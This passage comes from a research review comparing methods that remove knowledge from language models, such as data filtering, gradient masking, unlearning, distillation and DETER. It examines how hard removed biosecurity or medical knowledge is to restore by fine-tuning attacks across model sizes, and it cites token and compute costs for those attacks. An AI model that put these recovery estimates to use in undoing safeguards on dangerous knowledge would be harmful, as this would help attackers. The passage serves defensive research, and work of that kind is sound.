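Samples that get past the filter are the problem that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set out to solve. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, lets the model train on the unwanted text but steers what it learns into a small reserve of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

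- When a classifier is confident that a text belongs to the forget set, the model processes it as usual and computes the gradients for all its parameters. The method then sets the gradients outside the reserve to zero, so that only the reserve learns from the text.
- When the classifier is confident that a text is harmless, the method switches off the reserve while the model processes it. The rest of the model therefore learns to work without the reserve.
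- All remaining text trains the whole model in the normal way. Any unwanted text that the classifier misses ends up here.

After training, the developer sets every parameter in the reserve to zero.

Shilov and colleagues argue that most of what the model learns from the missed text ends up in the reserve, even though nothing confines it there. Their explanation is that once the labelled text has taught the reserve to handle a subject, the model relies on the reserve for other text on that subject, so the largest updates go there too. To check this, they measured gradients in a trained model with all the masking turned off. Forget text mainly updated the reserve, and harmless text mainly updated the rest. The pattern was much weaker among the parameters outside the reserve, which received updates of similar size from both kinds of text.

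The evidence on model size comes from experiments on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Shilov and colleagues reserved part of each layer for Spanish: 1 of the 32 attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens, and 64 neurons. They then hid some of the Spanish among the unlabelled text to imitate a classifier that misses it.

They measure how much of the hidden Spanish the model keeps as leakage:

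leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ hidden Spanish tokens

For example, when they hid 20% of the Spanish, the model trained on 144 million hidden tokens. After they deleted the reserve, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed text as any other model does.

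Shilov and colleagues compared models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, with training text scaled to match. Leakage was lower in the larger models at every proportion of hidden Spanish, even though they reserved a smaller share of their neurons for Spanish. The number of reserved neurons was the same at all sizes, which made up an eighth of each layer in the smallest model and one thirty-second in the largest. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish hidden.

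Deleting parameters can make a model give extremely low probabilities to certain tokens, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge survives. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the score of each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss, but they left the correction out of the leakage comparison to keep it simple. Some of the low leakage could therefore be superficial, and there is no way to tell whether that share changes with model size.

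They expect ordinary filtering to work less well as models grow, based on research on data poisoning, where someone plants harmful samples in the training text. The number of samples needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow, so a larger model would need a more accurate filter for the same protection. Rathi and Radford's results conflict with this, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, yet the slowdown still rose with model size. Poisoned samples are also written to have an effect, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of stray paragraphs of medicine.

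Leakage is again measured before any attack. Shilov and colleagues ran a relearning test on only one model size, 254 million parameters. The model was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered baseline.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
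| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The unfiltered baseline was trained on roughly 190 million biology tokens, counting repeats. Restoring the knowledge after filtering or Selective Gradient Masking therefore took nearly half as much biology text as teaching it originally, while restoring it after RMU took about 7% as much. Selective Gradient Masking and a strict filter were equally hard for an attacker to overcome.

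Before the attack, Selective Gradient Masking had looked considerably better than filtering. Shilov and colleagues also convert loss into equivalent compute. By that measure, an unfiltered model would have needed 4% to 5% of the compute to match the biology loss of the two filtered models, and 1% to match that of the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking. These are slowdowns of 20 to 25 times and 100 times, though the 100 is another extrapolation because their unfiltered models span a factor of only about 56 in compute. Yet an attacker needed almost the same number of tokens to recover the knowledge in each case. The medical experiments also showed a large difference in slowdown but a small difference in the tokens needed for recovery, so we can't assume that relearning is harder in larger models just because they leak less.

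The method also made the model worse at general knowledge, where its loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 5% less compute. But both filtered models did slightly better than the baseline on general knowledge because they used the freed compute to train on other text.

### Unlearning models of different sizes

Filtering and Selective Gradient Masking both act during pretraining. For unlearning, the most direct support for this view comes from Di Gennaro and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5 models. Forgetting scores were similar across sizes, but larger models kept more of their other abilities.

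This result is more impressive than it first appears because the larger models had memorised more before unlearning. Di Gennaro and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and measured how closely its answers matched the originals. The score grew in proportion to N^0.269 for the original questions and N^0.111 for reworded ones, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would thus score about 1.9 times as high on the original wording and 1.3 times as high on the rewording. After the models unlearned a tenth of the authors, their scores on those authors were similar, so the larger models had lost more.

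They obtained this pattern with two methods, SimNPO and their own margin self-correction. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not compare each text's probability with its probability under the original model. At each token of the forget set, margin self-correction compares the model's score for the original next token with the combined score of the most likely alternatives, and lowers the original token's score only if its lead is too large. Its training also includes a retain loss and stops once the original token's lead is too large at only a small fraction of positions.

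A method that stops at a fixed level of forgetting will tend to give models of different sizes similar forgetting scores. The SimNPO results matter more because SimNPO has no such stopping rule. The rise in retained ability is harder to dismiss, and it would let a developer unlearn more aggressively in a larger model before its other abilities suffered too much.

These results don't show that the knowledge is harder to bring back in larger models, because Di Gennaro and colleagues compared the sizes straight after unlearning, with no relearning test. The models had also learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to erase than facts from pretraining.

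Another reason for caution is that margin self-correction leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, that changes the model's output. Someone who obtained the model without the adapter would have the original model, with none of its knowledge removed.

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested whether their unlearning survives quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding can undo small changes to the weights and bring back unlearned text. After rounding to 4 bits, models unlearned with margin self-correction still reproduced little of the news articles and books they were meant to forget. But the test covered only models with 7 billion parameters, and rounding involves no new training data, so the results don't show how the amount of retraining needed to recover the text changes with model size.

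## The view that the method and timing of removal matter more than size

Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU in models with 1.8 billion parameters. The third view starts from gaps like this between models of the same size. It holds that recovery speed depends mostly on whether the model learned a subject before unlearning it, never trained on it, or trained against it throughout pretraining. Size may still matter, but its effect may differ between methods.

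### Models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, then trained another with the same architecture on the English alone. The English-only model, which they call the oracle, represents the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then used distillation, in which a student model trains to match a teacher model's outputs, to make the bilingual model reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages. By the end, the two models' predictions were almost identical, so testing the bilingual model's outputs would have shown no remaining knowledge of Korean.

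Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the most successful attack at each point. The bilingual student relearned Korean much faster than the oracle. Another student, distilled from the oracle but with random starting weights, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The two students had the same size and teacher and nearly the same outputs, and differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual student's head start must have come from the weights it inherited. The result was the same when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

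Even if an unlearning method that adjusts outputs worked perfectly, the model could still relearn the subject much faster than one that had never trained on it.

Marosi and Antal measured the same kind of gap in chess, using practical removal methods. They started with models of 9.7 million to 163 million parameters that had learned to respond to check, and removed the skill in four ways:

- They continued training without in-check targets for 8 million tokens.
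- They did the same for 64 million tokens.
- They used gradient ascent on the in-check targets and ordinary training on everything else.
- They pushed the activations at in-check positions towards a random direction, as RMU does.

They compared each of these models with a never-trained model of the same size that had seen the same number of tokens, and started both counts at the same score. If an unlearned model started relearning with a probability of 0.4 on legal moves, they counted the never-trained model's tokens only from the point where it too had reached 0.4. To get from there to the target of 0.6, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the unlearned ones, depending on how the skill had been removed.

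When only 10% of the in-check targets returned, 51 of the 52 models that had once had the skill reached the target level, compared with 5 of the 13 never-trained models. Of those 51, 26 had reached it before the targets came back. Models unlearned by gradient ascent barely needed the removed data. After twelve steps of ordinary training without any in-check targets, they put 81% to 91% of their probability on legal replies rather than on moves that leave the king in danger. The same training changed the never-trained models' figure by less than 3 points.

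The gap was 4 to 11 times for ring-closing digits in molecular strings but nearly vanished in web text. For subject–verb agreement in models of 300 million parameters, never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as models that had lost the skill, so they sometimes learned it faster. Marosi and Antal attribute this to incomplete removal. Never-trained models chose the right verb form about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while models that had lost the skill still chose it 61% to 74% of the time. Counting tokens from the same score for both therefore leaves out the never-trained model's early learning, which may be the slowest part.

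The web-text models were also larger than any of the chess models in this comparison, and there were only seven matched cases. The smaller gap could therefore come from the incomplete removal, the kind of text or model size. The evidence that never-trained models are much harder to attack is strong for chess and molecules, and for Korean in a small model, but weak for the one natural-language skill that Marosi and Antal tested.

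### Moving an unlearned model into fresh weights

If the inherited weights are the problem, a developer can replace them. Lee and colleagues used a standard method to unlearn the forget set, then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialised model of the same size. The new model trains on the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer show the removed skill, so it has little opportunity to learn that skill.

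They tried this with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training the model to give every token equal probability on forget text. Each distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it came from, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This approach needs far fewer labels than filtering, because the unlearning step used less than 0.01% of the pretraining data as labelled examples and the distillation used unlabelled text.

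A student can lose the unwanted knowledge only as thoroughly as its teacher did. RMU did worst on arithmetic, where the unlearned teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly and had fallen to 62% on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep. With the even-probability method, the teacher scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction, and its student resisted relearning much better.

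Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The student starts from random weights when both are 1, and is almost the same as the unlearned model when α is near 0. As α rose, the student needed more training to recover its general ability but became harder to attack. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

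The results were less clear on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model of 2 billion parameters. UNDO made it harder for the model to relearn the WMDP questions on biology and computer security, but the model's score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, fell by 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation step, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining. That is plausible, but the smaller and larger experiments differ in the amount of distillation as well as in model size, so we can't tell whether UNDO gets harder to apply as models grow.

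### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the longest attack on a filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, or about 80 tokens per parameter. To filter out biosecurity knowledge, they asked another model to list key terms from the papers behind the WMDP biology questions. Their strict filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. A looser version sent the flagged documents in the short final stage of training to a classifier, which restored many of them. Neither version noticeably reduced unrelated abilities.

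O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP test's biology questions, well above chance. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options.

They attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the papers behind the test questions, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to send the activations on harmful text in a direction unrelated to their original one. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering before the attack, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biosecurity quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning left the filtered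 models' scores unchanged. This fits the chess results, where ordinary training restored a skill only in models that had once had it.

O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false biology to the final stage of pretraining, expecting that a model that had learned false information would be harder to correct than one that lacked the knowledge. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on such documents often raised their scores. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biology in general, which helped them guess. Filtering also did not affect whether the models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, whereas circuit breaking did.

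The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many attackers could afford, so the result is little guide to what a better-funded attacker could do. O'Brien and colleagues also used a single learning rate, and a tuned attack might have needed less data. Their study is strong evidence that the choice of method matters, but it can't show how much size matters in comparison because all their models were the same size.

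### Training against a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer could make a filtered model harder to teach by using the discarded documents as negative examples. They call this suppression during pretraining, and with medicine as the subject it works as follows:

1. Rank every document in the corpus by how medical it is, and remove the highest-ranked ones until they account for 20% of all tokens. This cut caught 99% of medical documents, although more than half of what it removed was not medical.
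2. Keep the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the corpus, as a forget set.
3. Pretrain the model on the remaining 80% of the corpus.
4. Every 50 pretraining steps, take one gradient-ascent step on the forget set. The learning rate for this step is the current pretraining rate multiplied by a suppression strength, normally 5.
5. Keep separate running averages of past updates for the two kinds of step, so that they affect each other only through the model's weights.

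In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent alone reduced models to gibberish. In DETER, ordinary training between ascent steps repairs most of the damage to other subjects, so the method needs no retain loss. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute. Loss on general text ended only 0.01 to 0.04 above the unfiltered baseline.

Glarou and Jaggi trained compute-optimal models of four sizes and measured recovery as Rathi and Radford did. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that each model needed to match the loss of its unfiltered baseline.

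| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The amount of data needed to undo document filtering or RMU changed little as the models grew ninefold. At the largest size, adding suppression increased the data needed to undo document filtering about 20-fold. But the amount needed to undo DETER also rose more than fivefold with model size, so size clearly matters for this method. The table therefore supports a modified version of the third view, in which the method determines both how much data recovery takes and whether that amount grows with the model.

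RMU does better than filtering here, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite, probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that had already trained on filtered data and so had little medical knowledge to hide. The two studies also differ on token filtering, which took about 9 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, but only 2.2 times as many in Glarou and Jaggi's. The difference between two versions of the same method can evidently be larger than the effect of a ninefold change in size in most columns of this table.

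The best evidence on timing comes from the models of 521 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi also ran gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining had finished, with a retain loss in place of the ordinary training steps. Recovery then took 1.06 times as many PubMed tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER, and the two methods reduced general ability by similar amounts. Starting suppression later in pretraining did not weaken it. When it began 60% of the way through, with the same number of ascent steps, recovery took 16 times as many tokens as after filtering, although the model did worse on biology questions. Suppression seems to need a long stretch of ordinary training around it, but it doesn't have to start at the beginning.

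### Why an ignorant model can still be easy to teach

Neither a filtered model nor a DETER model is trained to learn much medicine, yet the DETER model takes far more fine-tuning to relearn it. The DETER model's knowledge at release can't explain this, because a high loss doesn't guarantee resistance, as Rathi and Radford found with RMU. At the largest size, DETER's loss on PubMed text was 8 above the baseline's, so it typically gave the correct next token about 3,000 times less probability, while filtering raised the loss by only 0.2. When Glarou and Jaggi let the two kinds of training step share their running averages in a model of 113 million parameters, loss on PubMed rose by 11, compared with 0.5 when they kept the averages separate. Recovery took about the same number of tokens in both cases, and sharing also severely damaged the model's biology knowledge.

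Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, argue that what matters is how strongly new data can change the model. For a single small step of fine-tuning with learning rate η, they derive a limit of the form

gain in the forbidden ability ≤ η × L × g

L limits how quickly the ability can change as the weights move, and g is the size of the attacker's gradient in the directions that affect the ability. The formula omits smaller terms of order η². It also doesn't include the model's current score, so lowering that score doesn't by itself make the ability harder to teach.

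Their experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that had never trained on facts about 20 invented authors. They first applied unlearning methods to a few of these facts, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same authors. They scored it on how readily it could complete the new text from its opening. After NPO, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326. After RMU, it started lower, at 0.032, but still rose to 0.257.

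To find where in the network this learning happened, they first ran the attack on a copy of the model and identified the 10% of channels in each layer whose activations changed most. Blocking fine-tuning updates through those channels in the real attack cut the gain by about 24%. Their proposed defence pushes the inputs of such channels far below zero, where the activation function is so flat that almost no gradient passes through. They report that it resists fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods in several model families. Still, about three quarters of the gain remained even when they completely blocked the most responsive channels, so a developer would have to block learning through much more of the network to stop an attacker.

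The formula describes only one step, but an attacker takes many. Glarou and Jaggi do not establish why DETER slows learning, so it is also unclear whether a smaller gradient is the reason.

### How far these results settle the question of size

The recovery target strongly affects how strong each defence looks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens, while the largest filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's table recovered after 0.10 million. The subjects and attacks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each team measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked the models questions about biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers, which a model can lower by learning how such papers are written.

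Glarou and Jaggi's own exam results support this explanation. Their filtered model of 521 million parameters reached the recovery target, which was to match the baseline's loss on PubMed, without getting any better at medical questions. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the baseline's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above when it first reached the target.

DETER's advantage is also smaller on the exam results. At the same recovery point, the DETER model of that size was 2.32 above the baseline on medical questions, almost the same as the token-filtered model's 2.34. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens. By the end, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered models, which is what a developer would want, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. Token filtering also caught up with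 DETER sooner in the larger model. DETER's lead over the best filter shrinks with model size on medical questions but grows on PubMed loss.

The figures for filtering and RMU are also close to the smallest difference the test can detect. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 2.5 steps and 0.17 million is about four. Differences of a step or less could hide a real trend with size. DETER's rise from about 10 steps to 51 is too large to explain this way, but the factor of 20 comes from dividing by a very small number of steps.

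At the largest size, Glarou and Jaggi also lowered the suppression strength from 5 to 3 and raised the share of tokens hidden by token filtering from 15% to 20%, to keep general ability comparable across sizes. In their smaller models a weaker setting usually made recovery easier, so the change probably didn't inflate DETER's result at the largest size. But the last row of the table still differs from the others in more than size. Without that row, the effort needed to recover the knowledge after DETER hardly rose between 113 and 224 million parameters and then more than tripled at 521 million, which is too irregular to extend to much larger models. In the runs that started suppression 60% of the way through training, the effort rose more evenly, from 3.7 to 6.8 to 16 times that needed after filtering, though the suppression strength also fell at the largest of the three sizes.

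Each model in the table also comes from a single pretraining run. Glarou and Jaggi averaged over three fine-tuning seeds, but the seeds changed only the order of the PubMed papers. The averages therefore don't measure how much the results would vary if the same model were pretrained again from different random weights.

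## Whether the answer depends on the unit in which recovery is counted

Glarou and Jaggi count recovery in PubMed tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford express it as a share of pretraining compute. An attacker who has to rent hardware would care about the absolute amount of compute. These units are interchangeable for any one model, but they can give opposite trends across models of different sizes, which accounts for part of the disagreement about size.

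### Converting between tokens, share and compute

The conversions need only the size of the model and the length of its pretraining:

share of pretraining = recovery tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

recovery compute ≈ constant × recovery tokens × parameters

The second formula is approximate and assumes a fixed amount of arithmetic per parameter for each token. The share is the same whether we count tokens or compute, because pretraining and fine-tuning run on the same parameters.

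Glarou and Jaggi pretrained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 2.3 billion tokens for the smallest model to 20.6 billion for the largest. The table converts their results for document filtering and for DETER, which adds gradient-ascent steps to pretraining on filtered data.

| Method | Parameters | PubMed tokens to recover | Share of pretraining | Compute, relative to the smallest model |
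|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.0058% | 1 |
| Document filtering | 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.0027% | 1.8 |
| Document filtering | 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.0012% | 4.3 |
| Document filtering | 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 7.0 |
| DETER | 113 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% | 1 |
| DETER | 224 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% | 2.4 |
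| DETER | 521 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% | 19 |
| DETER | 1,030 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 49 |

Among the four filtered models, recovery in the largest took about a quarter fewer tokens than in the smallest and about one-twelfth the share of pretraining, but seven times as much compute.

DETER's recovery tokens rose more than fivefold and its compute 49-fold, yet the share fell by about two fifths. However, the share rose between 224 and 521 million parameters, and Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine less strongly in the largest model, so it is safer to call DETER's share roughly flat.

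The pattern follows from a simple rule. Suppose the tokens needed grow as N^a, where N is the number of parameters. Under compute-optimal training, pretraining tokens grow in proportion to N, so

share ∝ N^(a − 1) and compute ∝ N^(a + 1)

As models get larger, the share falls if a is below 1, and compute rises if a is above −1. All three units therefore agree on the direction only if a is above 1 or below −1. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, a is about −0.1 for filtering and 0.8 for DETER, so the units disagree for both methods, and neither value is close to −1.

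A falling share is therefore weak evidence that larger models are easier to attack. If recovery took three fine-tuning steps at every size, the share would still fall ninefold across these models because pretraining grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford report a falling share from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Pretraining grew about thirtyfold over that range, so the number of tokens needed for recovery fell only if the share fell by more than pretraining grew.

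The clearest example of easier recovery also depends on whether recovery is measured in data or compute. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, the 64-million-parameter model needed less than a third as much data as the 9.7-million-parameter model to regain the withheld skill, but nearly twice as much compute.

### Which unit suits which question

Tokens are the relevant unit for an attacker who struggles to find text on the removed subject. Glarou and Jaggi's attacks ran through PubMed once without repeating anything, so every token counted in the table is new text. By this measure, document filtering protected models of different sizes about equally, and DETER protected larger models better. Published medical papers are plentiful, but text on a dangerous technique may be scarce.

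For an attacker short of compute, the relevant measure is tokens multiplied by parameters, and by that measure both methods take more compute to undo in larger models. But the amounts are tiny. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a filtered model of 6.9 billion parameters used 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. By the formula above, undoing DETER in the largest model would take about a minute on the same hardware, and undoing filtering about three seconds. If filtering still took 0.1 million tokens to undo at 100 billion parameters, the compute would equal about five minutes on those two processors, although the attacker would need many more to hold the model.

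A developer choosing between methods can avoid this problem by comparing them at one model size. In the largest model, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much training as undoing filtering. The ratio is the same in tokens, share of pretraining or compute, because the model size and pretraining run are the same for both methods. The choice of unit therefore largely doesn't affect the evidence that the method matters, but it does affect the evidence on model size.

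The share of pretraining is useful for comparing an attack with the training needed to build such a model from scratch. It is less useful for judging danger, since an attacker with a copy of the weights doesn't need to repeat the pretraining. It also depends on how long the developer pretrained. Marosi and Antal compare O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which amounted to 0.055% of pretraining, with their own retraining of the model filtered for the programming language Rust, which ran to 13%. The first figure makes the attack look very short, but O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on about 80 tokens per parameter and Marosi and Antal on about half a token, so the denominators of the two percentages differ by a factor of about 140.

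The two runs were similar in total length, at 305 million tokens for O'Brien and colleagues and 500 million for the other. O'Brien and colleagues used far more tokens on the removed subject, because their attack consisted entirely of biology papers, while only about 1.1 million of the other run's tokens were Rust. The difference in shares therefore can't explain why their filtered models resisted the attack.

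Marosi and Antal's own unit, the percentage of the tokens that a same-size model needs from scratch, avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the length of pretraining. But when they vary the batch size, the amount of text in each training step, the percentage can fall even though recovery takes more data. From its last checkpoint, the smallest chess model in the table of returns needed 27 steps and 0.9 million tokens with 16 sequences per step, and 5 steps and 2.5 million tokens with 256. The larger batch used nearly three times as much data, but the percentage fell from 1.35% to 0.65% because training from scratch took 389 million tokens instead of 64 million.

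### The deficit a filter leaves and the cost of closing it

Changing the unit can't resolve every disagreement, because researchers also use "effective" for two different quantities. One is how far the filtered model falls behind a normal one before anyone attacks it, and the other is how much fine-tuning it takes to close that gap. Rathi and Radford measure the first as a compute slowdown and the second with a fine-tuning attack.

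Marosi and Antal derive a formula for the deficit, which they call the thinning relation. It concerns king safety in chess. They score a model on positions in check by the probability it gives to legal escapes, divided by the total it gives to legal escapes and to moves that leave the king in danger. At the same background loss, a model that trained on only some of the replies to check falls below a normal model by

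change in log-odds = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

The retained fraction, f, is the share of the skill's training targets that stay in the loss. It is 1 for a normal model and 0 for one never trained on those targets. The corpus support, τ (tau), is how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the training data, relative to what it learns from the skill's own targets.

The derivation treats the model's prediction as a weighted average of two sources. The skill's own targets have weight f, and the rest of the data has weight τ. A player in check always makes a legal escape, so the skill's own targets never favour an unsafe move, and unsafe moves get all their probability from the rest of the data. The odds of a legal escape then rise in a straight line with f:

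odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Dividing by odds(1) and taking the logarithm gives the formula, where τ/(1 + τ) equals odds(0)/odds(1). Marosi and Antal can therefore measure τ from one normal model and one never-trained model, then predict the deficit of every model in between without fitting anything.

Corpus support falls as models improve. It was about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 and about 0.0145 at 1.85. For a never-trained model, f is 0 and the two deficits are

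ln(0.15 / 1.15) ≈ −2.0 and ln(0.0145 / 1.0145) ≈ −4.2

Early in training, the never-trained model's odds of a legal escape are about 8 times lower than a normal model's, and later they are about 70 times lower. The table gives the deficit for other retained fractions.

| Targets kept | Deficit at background loss 2.8 (logits) | Deficit at background loss 1.85 (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
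| 10% | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 3% | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| None | −2.0 | −4.2 |

These values apply to a single position. The published scores pool the probabilities over thousands of positions, some of them already very easy or very hard for the model, and pooling shrinks the change to between 0.55 and 0.67 of its size. After pooling, the deficits for a never-trained model are roughly −1.2 and −2.5 logits.

The formula also implies a limit on the deficit an imperfect filter can cause. As τ approaches zero, the deficit approaches ln(f), so a filter that lets 3% of the material through can never set a model back by more than 3.5 logits at any position. Only a perfect filter's deficit would keep growing indefinitely. If medicine behaved like chess, the widening gap that Rathi and Radford found would eventually level off for any imperfect filter.

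### Why the deficit can widen while the cost falls

As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85, the normal model's pooled odds of a legal escape grew fivefold and the never-trained model's grew 1.5-fold, so the never-trained model's deficit widened. The normal model's growth also increased its surplus, the margin by which it had passed a fixed recovery target, and so reduced the retraining needed.

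In chess, as the never-trained model gets better at the rest of the game, the one rule it lacks accounts for a larger share of its errors, but the model has less besides that rule to learn before it catches up.

The models of molecular strings are an extreme case. The one that never trained on ring-closing digits was about 10 logits behind a normal model, and two training steps made up about 7 of them.

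Model size has little effect on the deficit when background loss is equal. Marosi and Antal found no clear trend in τ between 2.2 million and 431 million parameters. They also measured how much further background loss had to fall before models with 10% of their in-check targets became as competent as normal ones. This delay was between 0.29 and 0.49 for models of 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, and it changed by at most 0.03 per tenfold increase in size. Larger models have wider deficits mainly because they get further in training.

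### Where the thinning relation fits badly

The formula works very well for chess. Its typical error was 0.04 logits for 15 models with 9.7 million parameters and 0.09 for four models with 64 million. Using ln(f) alone, without the rest of the corpus, gave errors of 0.92 and 1.59.

It also worked fairly well for country capitals in 7-billion-parameter models that kept 30% of the relevant targets. The typical error was 0.14 logits, less than half the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. But this test covers only one retained fraction, and in one of the two runs the error rose to 0.25 late in training, when ln(f) alone matched more closely.

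The formula was much less accurate for other skills. Its errors at 9.7 million parameters were 0.26 logits for subject–verb agreement, 0.71 for a rule in the board game Othello and 0.80 for ring-closing digits. For closing brackets in nested sequences, the error was 1.7 logits, so the predicted odds were off by a factor of more than five. Marosi and Antal could reduce all these errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 by fitting τ and the pooling factor separately at each background loss, but then the formula describes the deficit rather than predicting it.

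A likely reason is the assumption that two models with the same background loss represent a position in the same way, whatever share of the skill's targets they trained on. A model that never has to close a ring may not keep track of which rings are open. The formula underestimated the deficit in the three skills where never-trained models had no ability, which fits this explanation. A dangerous subject that has little in common with the rest of the training text may be more like these skills than like chess.

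### The choice of recovery target

A tester first has to decide what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, count a model as recovered when it matches the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger unfiltered models are better at medicine, so this target gets harder as model size increases. A fixed target, like the one in the chess experiments, is easier for larger models to reach.

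The choice of target can determine the result. After document filtering, Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. If the target were the loss of an unfiltered model with 224 million parameters, the filtered model would meet it before any fine-tuning. With its actual target, it needed fine-tuning like every other model.

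Results on filtered models mostly follow this pattern. Larger chess models needed less training to reach a fixed target, while Marosi and Antal's whole-subject models and Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, whose targets rose with size, showed no such reduction. Glarou and Jaggi's models were an exception: they also had to match their baselines, but needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew. The studies also differ in subject and attack, so the target can explain only part of the contrast.

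Near the baseline, a small change in the target can also greatly change the number of tokens needed. Marosi and Antal's Rust model closed half of the gap after 9.4 million tokens but needed 341 million, 36 times as many, to close nine tenths of it. As a percentage of the tokens an unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy, the requirement rose only from 2.1% to 13%, because the unfiltered model also needed many more tokens to reach the higher accuracy.

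Even the rule for deciding when a model has reached the target can affect the result. In the experiment on capitals, Marosi and Antal smoothed the scores over five evaluations. When training started from the second-to-last checkpoint of one run, the smoothed score reached the target after 11% of the tokens needed from scratch, but a single evaluation first exceeded the target after 3%.

The choice of measure can change which method looks better. When Glarou and Jaggi's models had just matched the baseline's loss on PubMed, the DETER models still had a higher loss on medical questions than the models with token filtering, by 0.70 at 113 million parameters and 0.42 at 224 million. At 521 million there was no difference, although DETER's lead in the number of PubMed tokens needed to match the baseline was much larger than at the smaller sizes.

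A fixed level of ability suits questions about harm, since the knowledge needed to do damage doesn't depend on the size of the model supplying it. But somebody has to choose that level, and one low enough for small models to reach may have little to do with danger. A same-size baseline is better for judging how much of a removal survives an attack.

### What studies would need to report

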